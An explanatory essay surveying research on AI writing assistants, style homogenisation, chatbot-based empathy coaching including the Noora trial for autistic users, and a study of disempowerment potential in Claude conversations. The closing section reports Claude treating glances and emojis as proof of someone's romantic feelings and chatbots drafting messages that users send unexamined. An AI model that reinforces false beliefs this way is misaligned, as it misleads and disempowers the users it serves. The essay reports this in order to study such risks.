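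The model represents a person's style by how often they use various features of language. One feature is enough to follow the argument. Suppose that Ruth prefers a blunt phrasing, such as "This is late", 90% of the time, and Owen prefers it 30% of the time. Both use an assistant that is blunt 50% of the time. In each round of writing, a person moves part of the way from their current style towards a target:

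new style = (1 − α) × current style + α × target

target = (1 − λ)r + λq

Here *r* is the person's preferred style and *q* is the assistant's. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the pull to conform, and α sets how quickly the person adapts. A person who reaches the target has no reason to move again, so each writer settles at (1 − λ)r + λq. With λ = 0.5, this gives:

Ruth: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%

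Owen: 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 50% = 40%

The gap between them has halved, from 60 points to 30. If α is also 0.5, Ruth goes from 90% to 80% in the first round and 75% in the second, while Owen goes from 30% to 35% and then 37.5%. A smaller α would slow them down but wouldn't change where each of them ends up.

The assistant's own style has no effect on the final gap. Both writers add the same amount, λq, so subtracting Owen's style from Ruth's cancels it and leaves (1 − λ) times their original difference. An assistant that was blunt 10% of the time would make both writers gentler, but they would still finish 30 points apart.

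Retraining the assistant on its users' writing might seem bound to make things worse. Sourati and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which people absorb a model's habits and pass them back to later models. Suppose that a company keeps retraining the assistant on Ruth's and Owen's messages, giving them equal weight. The assistant settles at the average of their styles, which works out at 60%, and the writers settle at:

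Ruth: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%

Owen: 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 60% = 45%

The shared norm has moved from 50% to 60%, but the gap is still 30 points. When everyone conforms equally, the retraining loop shifts the norm without bringing people closer together. If some people conform more than others, retraining can also change the gap. In the researchers' main simulation, where the pull to conform varied, retraining left the writers less diverse.

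The model treats each person's preferred style as fixed, which is an important limitation for coaching. It cannot represent a case like Maya's, who went to a chatbot because she wanted to change her style.

### Personalised assistants

If Ruth and Owen each have an assistant that learns from their own writing, they are no longer pulled towards the same point. In Thejaswi and colleagues' model, a number ρ sets how much each assistant learns from its own user, with the rest coming from everyone's writing. At ρ = 0.5, with the pull to conform still at 0.5, Ruth's assistant settles at 70% blunt and Owen's at 50%. Ruth herself then settles at 80% and Owen at 40%, a gap of 40 points instead of 30. At ρ = 1, each assistant matches its user's preferred style, and the gap remains at the full 60 points. In simulations with 100 invented writers, the final diversity score was three times as high with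 full personalisation as with none.

Evidence from real tools is much thinner. In *Who Owns the Text* (2026), a writing assistant without personalisation defaulted to phrases about an "innovative mindset" and the company's vision. After the researchers gave it a graduate-school personal statement, its suggestions matched that document's formal, aspirational tone. But matching a writer's formality is easier than preserving what is distinctive about them. Thousands of other applicants could also have sent one of the suggestions, "I thrive in dynamic environments where innovation meets impact".

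Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built *PersonaMail*, an email assistant that lets people save and reuse the tones and edits that worked for them. In an early interview, one user complained that chatbots always open with "I hope this message finds you well", and said they always replaced it with their own greeting. The phrase "finds you well" was also among the most common email suggestions in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. In a test with 16 people, participants rated PersonaMail's drafts 5.81 out of 7, compared with 4.31 for a standard chatbot's, and worked faster with PersonaMail. The test did not measure whether different people's emails stayed different, so it is stronger evidence that personalisation is convenient than that it keeps people from sounding alike.

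Personalisation could also preserve habits that a user wants to change. An assistant that had learned from Maya's old emails would reproduce her habit of telling Daniel that his late work was no trouble. To help her, it would also need to learn how she wants to change, and her past messages contain little evidence of that.

### When conforming costs other people something

People might be expected to resist an assistant that made them sound too much like everyone else. Thejaswi and colleagues argue that they may not resist enough, because part of the cost falls on others. In this part of the model, people choose their own λ. Three numbers affect the choice: *b*, the benefit of sounding clear and polished, *c*, the cost of departing from one's own style, and θ, the value of being different from other writers. If everyone has the same values and *b* is more than twice θ, then:

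what each person chooses: λ = (b − θ) / (b − θ + c)

what is best for the group: λ = (b − 2θ) / (b − 2θ + c)

If *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and θ = 1, each person chooses λ = 2/3, although the group would be better off at λ = 1/2. The group's formula has an extra θ because a difference between two people benefits both of them. Someone who moves towards the norm considers their own loss of distinctiveness, but not the contrast that everyone else loses. At some parameter values, everyone conforms even though the group would do best if nobody did.

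The model measures distinctiveness as a person's average distance from everyone else, so even someone who refuses to conform loses distinctiveness when others conform. In practice, an unusual letter may attract more attention when the others in the pile are identical, in which case refusing to conform would become more rewarding as more people conformed. The formulas also assume that each writer departs from the norm in a separate way, but people often share quirks with family, friends or others in their region.

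There is also a good case for some convergence. Shared conventions help people understand each other, and a manager with 40 emails to read will be glad to find the request in the first line. Agarwal and colleagues' Indian participants finished their texts 35% faster with suggestions, and many people writing in a second language want help with formal English. Some may also prefer that readers can't guess where they come from. Thejaswi and colleagues accept that convergence can be useful. In their model, if nobody values being different, θ is zero, the two formulas give the same answer, and conformity does no harm.

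The value of θ should be close to zero for a request for leave and larger for an apology or a story about one's own life. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) suggests that hesitation and irregular phrasing may be evidence in a personal narrative. If everyone's apologies became equally fluent, Daniel would find it harder to tell from the wording whether a colleague was sorry, even if that colleague had written every word without help.

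## Lend an Ear: a coach that taught empathic replies

An AI that comments on people's replies but leaves the writing to them might teach a skill without making everyone sound alike. This approach also fits the findings of a study described in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026). People rated expressions of empathy from an AI more highly than those from humans, but still preferred to receive empathy from a human, even when it was of lower quality. A grieving friend may therefore be better served by a person who has learned to comfort than by a better-written message from a chatbot.

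In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), Kumar and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could teach people to comfort others. They built a web platform called Lend an Ear and randomly assigned 968 American adults to different kinds of training on it.

### Three conversations, with feedback in between

Each participant held three text conversations, each with a different character played by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Every character had one of five troubles: losing a job, missing a promotion, feeling undervalued at work, a mother's cancer or a father's death. Participants had about four minutes per conversation to offer support, and the experiment took around 20 minutes.

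The control group went straight from one conversation to the next. A second group watched two videos, totaling 92 seconds, in which an expert explained how to comfort a friend. A third received written feedback from an AI coach, also GPT-4o, after the first and second conversations and could ask it questions. The fourth group had both the videos and the coach. Nobody had help during a conversation, and each conversation involved a new problem, so the later scores measure participants' own skill.

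The researchers gave the AI coach examples of good feedback from a human coach. In one, a user tells someone who has just missed a promotion that it is disappointing, then suggests talking to the boss. The human coach praises the first part but says that the advice came too early and without permission. Instead of offering a solution, the coach recommends putting the other person's experience into words, for instance by saying that "it must be really tough to put in so much effort and feel overlooked", and then inviting them to say more.

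In their first conversation, one of the participants who improved most talked with a character named Rachel, who said that her mother had cancer. The participant mentioned their own mother's diagnosis, told Rachel to take "one day at a time as you will too" and advised her to take leave from work. By the third conversation, with a man who had lost his father, the participant was asking what he had wanted his father to know and what his fondest memory was. The participant hadn't fully learned the lesson, though, and also told him that his father wouldn't want him to feel sad.

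### Which replies improved

An AI scored every conversation from 1 to 5 on six behaviours. The overall score, which ranges from −12 to 12, adds the scores for validating emotions (treating them as understandable), encouraging the other person to elaborate, and demonstrating understanding, for example by paraphrasing. It subtracts the scores for giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself, and dismissing emotions.

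The videos raised this score by 0.55 standard deviations (SD), the coach by 0.98 and the two together by 1.26. One SD was 2.9 points. The control group's scores hardly moved, so people learned almost nothing from two extra conversations without feedback.

The gains differed by behaviour. The table shows each group's change relative to the control group's, in standard deviations. In the last three rows, a negative number is an improvement.

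| Behaviour | Videos | AI coach | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Validating emotions | +0.23 | +0.47 | +0.61 |
| Encouraging elaboration | +0.20 | +0.59 | +0.56 |
| Demonstrating understanding | +0.25 | +0.46 | +0.58 |
| Giving unsolicited advice | −0.56 | −0.57 | −0.88 |
| Turning to oneself | +0.09 | −0.22 | −0.14 |
| Dismissing emotions | −0.31 | −0.43 | −0.62 |

A minute and a half of video reduced advice-giving as much as two rounds of personal feedback did. The coach's main advantage was teaching people what to say instead, particularly getting them to ask questions. The changes in self-centred replies could be due to chance, both for the videos alone and for the combined training.

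The comparison is slightly biased in the coach's favour. The coach gave feedback on exactly the six behaviours that the AI later scored, while the second video recommended a partly different list that included offering help, expressing affection and telling the friend that they are not alone. Some of the gap between the coach and the videos may therefore come from what they taught rather than from the personal feedback.

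Conversations after coaching contained about as many words and turns as those before it, so participants didn't achieve their gains by writing more. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence that the benefits depended on age or sex.

### Feeling empathy and showing it

Before the conversations, participants completed two questionnaires about their empathy. One included a question about whether they would feel pain in their own leg if a film character injured a leg. The answers accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in how well people expressed empathy.

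People were no better at judging how they had just done. After their conversations, 87% said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the AI scorer rated only 9% as doing so effectively. For encouraging the other person to elaborate, the figures were 74% and 18%. Someone like Jimmy, the technician who felt he had absorbed his chatbot's lessons, could easily be mistaken about how he comes across.

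Kumar and colleagues conclude that many people feel empathy but don't know how to express it. The improvement after a few minutes of coaching fits that explanation, since participants probably didn't become kinder that quickly. But the questionnaires mostly measured how readily people catch others' emotions, not how much they cared about the fictional character in the exercise. Some participants may have felt little for that character even if they are sensitive with their friends.

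People might doubt the sincerity of sympathy that follows a lesson, as they tend to discount an apology written with AI. Kumar and colleagues reply that doctors and therapists train in expressing empathy, and no one concludes that their concern is fake. Their data also suggest that skilful wording was already a poor guide to what people felt, in which case teaching more people to use it removes little evidence of their feelings. This second argument is weaker for close friends and partners, who know each other's usual way of speaking and were not studied in the experiment.

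### Did the replies become more alike?

Kumar and colleagues say that the coach improved people's replies without homogenising them. To test this, they scored how similar messages were in meaning, much as Agarwal and colleagues had done with whole texts. For each message, they found the closest match by another participant in the same training group, at the same point in the experiment and on the same trouble. The measure is:

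novelty = 1 − similarity to the closest message by someone else

If the closest match has a similarity of 0.6, the message's novelty is 0.4. The researchers averaged the novelty scores of the messages in each conversation, and the typical conversation scored between 0.40 and 0.44 in every group.

By the third conversation, novelty was lower than in the control group by 0.011 with the coach, 0.015 with the videos and 0.024 with both. Chance could explain the first difference but not easily the other two. Combining the coach and the videos was the most effective training, and it also reduced novelty the most.

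The fall of 0.024 is small compared with the gap between humans and AI models, but looks larger compared with the ordinary differences between participants. Kumar and colleagues had four AI models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.8, play the supporter in the same scenarios. The models' conversations averaged between 0.18 and 0.20 for novelty, compared with about 0.44 for randomly chosen human ones, so the fall covers about a tenth of that gap. Among participants, the middle half of scores covered a range 0.063 to 0.077 wide, depending on the group, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.05 if the scores follow a bell curve. The fall then has an effect size of nearly 0.5, which is usually called moderate. For the coach alone, the same calculation gives about 0.2.

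The measure can also miss a group losing one of its styles, even though it detects people writing near-copies of each other's messages. Suppose four people score 0, 1, 9 and 10 on a scale from practical to emotional support. Each is one point from their nearest neighbour, and the average distance between pairs is about 6.3 points. If the two practical people switch to emotional support, the scores might become 7, 8, 9 and 10. Everyone is still one point from their nearest neighbour, but the average distance has fallen to about 1.7. Agarwal and colleagues' method would detect this change because it compared every pair of texts.

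This matters because the training was meant to move practical people towards emotional support. The highest-scoring tenth of human conversations were already less novel (0.35 to 0.38) than conversations chosen at random. If high-scoring replies resemble each other, teaching more people to write them should make a group's replies more alike. A longer course could increase both the gains and the similarity between replies.

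The evidence against copying is stronger. Participants used one of the coach's full example phrases in only 1.3% of conversations in the coach group, and just once in the combined group. They reused at least one three-word sequence from the examples, such as "it sounds like" or "tell me more", in about a quarter of conversations, but these phrases are common, so some of this overlap would have occurred without a coach.

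Kumar and colleagues also found no sign that participants started to sound like chatbots. They looked for five sequences of moves that language models tend to follow when they console someone, such as sympathy followed by advice, and found no steady rise in the most common one. They also ran 50 conversations from each group through a program that detects AI writing. It flagged 6% of participants' texts in the coach group and 14% in the control group, but the samples are too small to show that coaching made people sound more human.

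It is therefore fair to say that wording in the coach-only group "did not homogenize", if that means any change was too small to detect reliably. The claim is too strong for the combined group, and the novelty measure cannot show whether people came to comfort others in fewer ways. The comparison with the simulated supporters still favours coaching over ready-made messages. Claude Opus 4.8's messages averaged 11.6 out of 12 for empathy, far above those of most participants, but if everyone sent them, friends in similar trouble would receive much the same message.

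### One idea of empathy, applied three times

GPT-4o played the person in trouble, coached the participants and scored the results. The coaching and the scoring used the same list of six behaviours, so a participant who followed the coach's instructions would score better almost by definition. The trial shows that people can learn those behaviours quickly, but separate evidence is needed to show whether the behaviours comfort real people.

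The characters could not supply that evidence, because the researchers had written the same idea of empathy into them. In the background story for the character who missed a promotion, her friends tell her that she is amazing and will get it next time, but she needs someone to acknowledge that it hurts. The other four stories follow the same pattern. Many people in trouble want this kind of acknowledgement, but a colleague who has just lost her job may want help with her CV, and a widower may be tired of being asked how he feels. The coach allowed advice if the other person agreed to it, which covers some of these cases.

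Earlier work by some of the same researchers supports using an AI as the judge. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) reports that three language models judged empathy in text conversations almost as well as experts and much better than ordinary people. But an AI that agrees with experts may also share their assumptions about what good comfort is.

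Kumar and colleagues therefore asked 150 people with no training in the six behaviours to compare conversations about the same trouble and choose the one that would make someone feel more heard. People picked the conversation the AI had scored higher 51% of the time when the scores differed by one point, which is about chance, 73% when they differed by five, and 93% when they differed by ten. Ordinary people's judgments of what makes a good conversation therefore largely match the AI's scores, which is the best answer to the charge of circularity.

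The test is weaker evidence of the size of the coach's effect. Kumar and colleagues estimate that an observer would prefer a conversation after coaching about two-thirds of the time. Their statistical model of the raters' choices gives about 62% for the coach's average gain of 2.9 points, averaged over the five troubles. The improvement is real, but observers would often miss it. The raters also compared conversations from across the whole experiment, not one person's conversations before and after coaching, so their choices validated the scale but did not directly confirm the gains. The raters were onlookers, and nobody in trouble received the messages and said whether they helped.

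The findings are also limited because all the participants lived in the United States and the characters were strangers or acquaintances. Between old friends, a joke or a shared memory may help more than a well-phrased acknowledgement. Kumar and colleagues expect the same basic skill to carry over, with different wording, but did not test this. The researchers did not follow up with participants, so the gains could have faded by the next day. Finding out would take a trial that follows people's real relationships.

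### What practice teaches without feedback

Two other experiments help explain why the control group learned nothing. Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, tested a training program called CARE on 94 novice counsellors in the United States and Britain. All practised with simulated patients for 20 minutes, and a randomly chosen half also received AI feedback on their replies. They chatted with different simulated patients before and after the practice so the researchers could measure any change.

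Among counsellors who received no feedback, the share of replies showing strong empathy fell by 9.6 percentage points (*d* = −0.52). Among those who received feedback, it rose by 5.4 points. Chance could explain that rise, but the difference between the groups was clear (*d* = 0.72). There is therefore stronger evidence that feedback prevented a decline than that it improved empathy.

The simulated patients probably caused part of the decline. Louie and colleagues had instructed them to resist suggestions, and both groups of counsellors made fewer inappropriate suggestions. But the patients did not respond differently to empathy, so counsellors who relied on the patients' reactions had no reason to keep offering it. Maya would run the same risk with a simulated Daniel, because she would learn to raise her voice if he gave way whenever she did.

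Practice without feedback also made the counsellors more confident in their ability to listen and explore a patient's feelings (*d* = 0.44), even though their empathy fell. Users who judged the program by how prepared they felt would therefore have recommended it.

The feedback also had drawbacks. One counsellor, after comparing their reply with the AI's more polished alternative, feared becoming "a generic text counselor". Another, who had worked with people with addictions, objected to the program's emphasis on empathy in a case involving children, saying they would have been calling child protection services. Judging replies by a single standard can miss such problems, because a warm reply can still be the wrong response to danger. CARE's scoring was also partly circular because the researchers trained the scoring programs and the feedback model on the same collection of expert comments,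 though those comments did come from people.

The second experiment is closer to what Maya wants. In *IMBUE*, Lin, Sharma and colleagues (2024) asked 86 people to describe two difficult conversations from their own lives, such as asking a boss for a raise. An AI then played the other person in the easier one. The program taught a method from psychotherapy that includes describing the facts without judgement, saying how one feels, asserting what one wants and staying calm and confident. Everyone rehearsed and had the worksheet that therapists use to teach the method. One group also received suggestions about which skill to use next and feedback on each message, which they could then revise.

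Skill scores rose by 17.6% with feedback and 0.1% without it (*d* = 0.59). Rehearsal alone raised people's confidence by 16.9% and reduced their fear by about a quarter, but feedback produced larger changes in both. In Lend an Ear, CARE and IMBUE, practice on its own did not improve empathy or skill, though in CARE and IMBUE it made people feel more capable.

Lin and colleagues also tested participants on a second, harder conversation, without feedback. The group that had received feedback in training scored higher on it than on the easier conversation before training, which suggests that the skill carried over. But the difference only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers had no earlier score on the harder conversation. The gains in confidence and calm did not clearly carry over. Maya might learn how to make a request by rehearsing with a simulated Daniel, yet still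 be just as frightened when confronting her mother. Here too, the AI model that gave the feedback also scored the results, and nobody tested the participants again later.

In *Comparing Automated and Human-Led Social Skills Training in Healthy Adults*, Honda, Morimoto and colleagues (2026) assigned 45 people to training with a human instructor, training with an automated one or a control group. The two trained groups had four weekly 30-minute sessions. Human raters who did not know which group anyone was in then judged participants in role-plays, so the results did not rely on an AI grading the skills it had taught.

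Only the human-led group improved significantly, and only in facial expression. Judging by the averages and spreads, the difference from the control group was large (*d* of roughly 0.8). Neither form of training produced significant differences in self-reported anxiety or social functioning.

With about 15 people in each group, however, the trial would often have missed any effect smaller than a *d* of 1. It could have missed a benefit as large as the one in Lend an Ear, so it is weak evidence that automated training fails. It is more useful as a reminder that text-based coaching leaves out nonverbal behavior, such as facial expressions. Maya could learn from a chatbot to tell Daniel plainly that his half of the report is late, but still undo the message by smiling apologetically as she says it.

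## Noora: training autistic people in empathetic replies

A trial of a program called Noora tested whether autistic people could use the skill they had practised with a real person. Participants aged 11 to 35 practised for four weeks and then talked to someone by video. The trial was much smaller than Kumar and colleagues' study of Lend an Ear, which did not include such a test. Many autistic people deny that their way of communicating needs correcting, so it matters whose idea of a good reply Noora taught, as well as whether users learned it.

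### How a practice round works

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*, by Koegel, Ponder and colleagues, describes Noora, a program that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 and draws on methods Koegel's team had already used face to face. In each round, the program displays a remark such as "My current job is too stressful" and reads it aloud. The user labels the remark positive, neutral or negative and is told whether the label is correct. The user then types or speaks a reply, and GPT-4 grades it as empathetic or not and explains the grade. Good replies trigger a burst of confetti. If the user replies "Well mine isn't", the program explains that this may sound uncaring and shows a better reply that expresses sympathy and asks whether the speaker is looking for another job.

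The researchers checked all of the roughly 330 opening remarks in advance and wrote the model answers by hand. During a session, the AI only grades and comments on the user's replies. This is done live because people can show empathy in too many ways for a fixed list of correct answers. The user cannot choose the subject or carry on chatting.

Noora has these limits because language models sometimes produce false or irrelevant statements, and because, according to earlier research, autistic adults may be very trusting of chatbots and could become more isolated if they used one for company. Koegel told Dolan (2026), in *Stanford scientists’ AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show*, that Noora "was not designed to be a 'friend' replacement". The drawback is that users practise only the first reply, such as "What's going on?", and not how to deal with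 the answer.

Two people checked 300 of Noora's grades and agreed with 85% of them. Noora had marked "Sorry to hear that. Me too." as wrong because it turned attention to the user, but both checkers thought it was a good reply to someone under stress.

### The trial

Koegel and colleagues accepted only people with a formal autism diagnosis who could keep up a 20-minute conversation but gave empathetic replies to no more than 60% of the emotional remarks in it. Fifteen used Noora and 15 went on a waiting list. Their average age was between 18 and 19, and 26 of the 30 were male. The researchers asked the Noora group to answer ten remarks a day, five days a week, for four weeks, for a total of 200. Twelve people answered more than 200, and one stopped after 55.

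The main test was a conversation without the AI. Before and after the four weeks, a specialist talked with each participant by video for about 20 minutes and mentioned at least three pieces of bad news and two of good news. In 28 of the 30 final conversations, the specialist did not know which group the participant was in. The standard for replies was modest. "Bummer" was an acceptable reply to news of a terrible day, but "Uh huh" and "Everyone has bad days. It's no big deal" were not.

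The Noora group gave good replies 16.7% of the time before training and 50.9% afterwards. The waiting-list group went from 28.9% to 31.4%. The researchers compared individual gains with a Mann–Whitney test, which in effect pairs every Noora user with every person on the waiting list:

number of pairs = 15 × 15 = 225

pairs in which the person on the waiting list gained more (U) = 35

share in which the Noora user gained more = (225 − 35) ÷ 225 ≈ 84%

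Chance alone would rarely produce such a lopsided result. The size of the benefit is less certain because the Noora group started 12 points behind. Each score depended on only a handful of remarks, so it was partly luck, and unusually low scores tend to rise on a second test. The Noora group's average gain was about 32 points larger than the other group's, but it finished about 20 points ahead, a gap that chance alone could explain in a trial this small. The true benefit is probably between those two figures, which would be one or two more good replies in a conversation with five emotional remarks.

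A technical fault also weakened the randomisation. Noora showed the first ten people assigned to it some remarks that did not call for empathy, so the researchers replaced those ten with ten new recruits matched to people already in the control group. Two-thirds of the Noora group therefore do not seem to have been assigned at random. The control group did no practice, so some of the gain may have come from practice alone, though practice without feedback barely helped in Lend an Ear.

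Even so, Noora's trial provides better evidence of transfer than most of the coaching experiments. Participants spoke to a person about new subjects, and people scored their replies. Before training, one participant responded to news of a twisted ankle with "I don't know what to say. Is that bad?" After training, the same participant responded to news of a friend's broken shoulder by expressing sympathy and asking whether the friend needed surgery.

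Users may have learned when to reply more than what to say. They identified the tone of Noora's remarks correctly 93% of the time. One person whose score in conversation rose from 20% to 100% had already replied well to 88% of the first 50 remarks in the program, which asked for an answer to every remark. In live conversation nobody prompts them to reply, and four weeks of practice may have made replying more automatic.

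Users liked the program, and 11 of the 15 said they could use the skills regularly in conversation. The researchers did not check whether users actually did so, measure friendships or employment, or retest people months later.

### Three interns at a hospital

Dolan describes a second study, in which three autistic hospital interns aged 19 to 22 used Noora before or after their shifts three days a week. In ordinary conversation, job coaches mentioned things like having made a mistake or feeling overwhelmed, and recorded the interns' replies.

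With only three people, the researchers could not usefully compare group averages, so they used a multiple-baseline design, in which each person starts training at a different time. If each person improves only after their own training begins, the training is a more likely cause than something that affects all three at once, such as a friendlier supervisor.

The first intern gave empathetic replies about half the time before training and between 75% and 100% of the time afterwards. The second started at about 29% and also rose to consistently high scores. The third didn't improve much until the researchers let him speak his answers instead of typing them, and he eventually reached 90%. These conversations were closer to daily life than a video call with a stranger. But the job coaches probably knew who had started training, and three interns are too few to show how often Noora would work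 for others.

### Whose standard is it?

Milton (2012), in *On the ontological status of autism*, argues that people work out meaning together in conversation, rather than by following a fixed set of rules that some can read and others can't. The more differently they experience the world, the more often they fail to understand each other. Milton calls this the "double empathy problem" because each side misunderstands the other, and rejects the idea that autistic people simply lack social insight. Non-autistic people rarely have these misunderstandings and tend to blame the other person. Autistic people have them every day and have had to learn the majority's ways to get by, while most non-autistic people have never needed to learn theirs. Training only the autistic person therefore treats a shared failure as one person's defect. Milton adds that autistic people can experience even well-meant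 attempts to make them more normal as an invasion.

The advocacy blog Autism Answers Back made the same objection to Noora directly. Its post *Noora* points out that the researchers wrote the model answers and never measured whether conversations felt better to the autistic participants or whether anyone understood them better. It also objects to the headline of Stanford HAI's *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism* (2025), which implies that autistic people have no empathy until they are taught it. The trial's results support the blog on this point, since most users could already tell good news from bad and had trouble wording a response. Twenty autistic people tried Noora before the trial, and the researchers changed the program in response, but its goal was already set by then.

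Evidence for the double empathy problem is mixed. In an early experiment, 72 people retold a story from person to person in chains. Chains that mixed autistic and non-autistic people lost more of the story than chains of only one group, as Milton's account predicts. But when Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, repeated the experiment with 311 people, mixed chains did no worse. This counts against the prediction, but it doesn't support the older view either, because the autistic chains passed on about as much as the others overall, though they lost details of a fictional story somewhat faster. *The double empathy problem* (2024) criticises the wider research for conflating several ideas, while Bollen and van Grunsven, in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis*, argue that the field urgently needs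 the hypothesis as an alternative to its existing assumptions.

Norms differ between the groups in at least one respect. *Communication in Autistic Adults* reports that eye contact and small signals of listening go with better rapport between non-autistic people, while fewer of these signals go with better rapport between autistic people. A coach that taught everyone to use them would improve some conversations and spoil others. The disappointing result from the story chains also doesn't answer the complaint about fairness, because even if autistic people did cause most of the misunderstandings, who should make the effort to prevent them would still be an open question.

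Another concern is masking, which means hiding autistic traits to fit in. In surveys, autistic adults who mask more tend to report more anxiety and depression, though it's unclear which comes first, since anxious people may have more reason to mask. If masking does cause distress, an effective coach could harm users by training them to mask more. Saying "I'm so sorry to hear that" may well be masking for a user who has to suppress their natural reply every time, but not for one who was already sorry and lacked the words. Noora's conversation test would score both users the same.

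### The case for teaching it anyway

Someone who is lonely or out of work now cannot wait for other people to get better at understanding autistic people. Colleagues will go on mentioning their headaches and holidays, and some will take silence for indifference. An autistic person who learns a usable reply gains an option and loses nothing, much as an immigrant who learns the local language can still speak their own at home. They can use the reply with a supervisor and drop it among friends. Withholding the training because the norm is unfair would mean deciding for them that they should bear the burden of challenging it. The replies Noora teaches are also fairly undemanding. "That stinks" would be enough, and the program does not require users to make eye contact or stop moving their hands.

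This seems right for an adult who sought out the training, but it is less convincing when refusing could have serious consequences. Dolan notes that autistic workers who cannot handle unwritten social rules can get poor reviews or lose their jobs. That is a good reason to want the skill, but it also means an intern whose job coach recommends Noora may not feel free to say no.

*It's the only thing I can trust* (2024) found a similar conflict over general-purpose chatbots. Autistic workers and a practitioner disagreed about a language model's advice on communicating at work, and the researchers saw this as part of an older dispute about whether designers should give users what they want or what is good for them. The users' wishes should count for a great deal, because they know what their jobs are like and have to live with the results, but they may not be able to tell whether the advice is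 good.

### What would settle it

Much depends on who chose the goal. Maya decided for herself that she wanted to be more direct, but an 11-year-old may be using Noora because a parent saw a flyer. Koegel and colleagues report that 51 of 53 people said they wanted to improve their social skills. They screened 53 people in total, so the other two were presumably the adolescents who declined to take part. People could refuse, but everyone else had volunteered for a study of social training, or had a parent who did, and the researchers excluded anyone who wasn't interested. The figure is therefore good evidence of what the participants wanted, but almost no evidence of what autistic people in general want.

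It also matters whether users can reject the norm without giving up the coaching. Noora's users could stop at any time, but they could not tell the program that they preferred to show sympathy by saying "Me too". Autism Answers Back suggests offering example answers by autistic writers and a choice of styles to practise, which would be fairly easy to add. General chatbots offer more freedom, but the norm they apply is harder to see. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) notes that some autistic people disclose their autism to get more personal advice, though they know the answer may rest on stereotypes. The researchers generated 345,000 responses from six language models to measure how disclosure changed the advice.

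The most important missing evidence is how Noora's users fare later. If a year on they had more friends or steadier jobs, used the replies when they chose to and were no more exhausted by company, the objection would be much weaker. The advocates' worry would be justified if users scored well in conversation but felt that they were acting all day. Researchers would have to ask about masking directly. One possible method comes from *Camouflaging in an everyday social context*, in which autistic adults talked for ten minutes with a stranger they wanted to impress, then looked back on the conversation. Find Trial's *Using AI to Improve Social Communication in Individuals with Autism* lists a planned enrolment of 540 for Stanford's wider project, which would be enough for a useful follow-up.

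A better trial would also train non-autistic people. In *Greater Social Interest Between Autistic and Non-autistic Conversation Partners*, Jones, Morrison and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 39 non-autistic men to either a short course on accepting autism or no training. They found more social interest between the partners after the course. An AI can teach this too. In *NeuroBridge* (2025), a non-autistic user writes a message to a simulated autistic acquaintance, sees three alternative wordings and picks the one they think an autistic reader would find clearest. Nobody has compared such training with Noora. If it improved conversations as much as Noora does, it would be hard to justify asking only the autistic person to practise.

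## Ready-made messages for romance and conflict

In April 2026, the artist Olivia Tai put a purple box on a folding table in a San Francisco park and invited passers-by to confess an AI secret. "I had ChatGPT date my boyfriend. Every text," one person wrote. Others admitted to using AI to write a breakup message or win an argument, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News. These people had left the writing to the chatbot, whereas Noora and Lend an Ear made users write every reply themselves.

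Some daters use chatbots more sparingly. ABC News' *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026) describes Marie Lansley, 36, who finds it easy to start conversations in person but asks ChatGPT and Claude for help on dating apps. Mason Naung, a student, thought an AI-written opening line could be useful but would consider later AI messages a "small red flag". Dani Cohen, a business owner, would rather get an AI-written farewell than hear nothing. These accounts show that people use chatbots this way, but not how often it goes wrong.

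### Three kinds of disempowerment potential

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of harm in about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. When the paper came out, Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and their two co-authors worked elsewhere. In the paper's framework, a conversation disempowers someone to the extent that it leaves them with false beliefs, value judgments that are not really their own, or actions at odds with their values. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript whether this had happened, so they rated each conversation's disempowerment potential, the risk that it would.

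Maya's trouble with Daniel can illustrate all three kinds of distortion potential. There is reality distortion potential if a chatbot that has heard only her side tells her that Daniel is definitely taking advantage of her, because she may come to believe something false. There is value judgment distortion potential if she asks whether Daniel deserves another chance and adopts the chatbot's verdict as her own. There is action distortion potential if the chatbot writes an ultimatum and she sends it, though she would rather have been patient.

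In romance, the first two often come before any message. Reality distortion was most often about what another person thought or felt. In one group of conversations, Claude treated glances, emojis and the timing of texts as proof that someone was in love with the user. A user who believes that will write a very different message from one who is unsure, even without help with the wording.

### How an AI rated the conversations

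To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded those with little bearing on the question, such as requests for computer code, which left about 110,000. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on all three kinds of potential, following written instructions. For action distortion, asking "should I send this now?" counted as mild, regularly handing over significant decisions as moderate, and handing over many decisions in several areas of life as severe. In its own summary of the research, Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

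| Kind of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Action distortion was the rarest kind at the severe level but the most common at the moderate level. Under the rating instructions, a chatbot that writes someone's personal messages with little input from them is rated moderate, so the severe rate greatly understates how common ready-made messages are. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

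These figures are rough. Sharma and colleagues compared Opus's ratings with a person's on 50 conversations. The two agreed exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time, but action distortion was among the harder things to rate. Even a few mistakes matter when the rate is 1 in 6,000, which implies about 250 severe cases in 1.5 million conversations. If Opus wrongly rated one conversation in 10,000 as severe, about 150 of those 250 would be false alarms. In a test, the screening step made the opposite error, discarding about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential.

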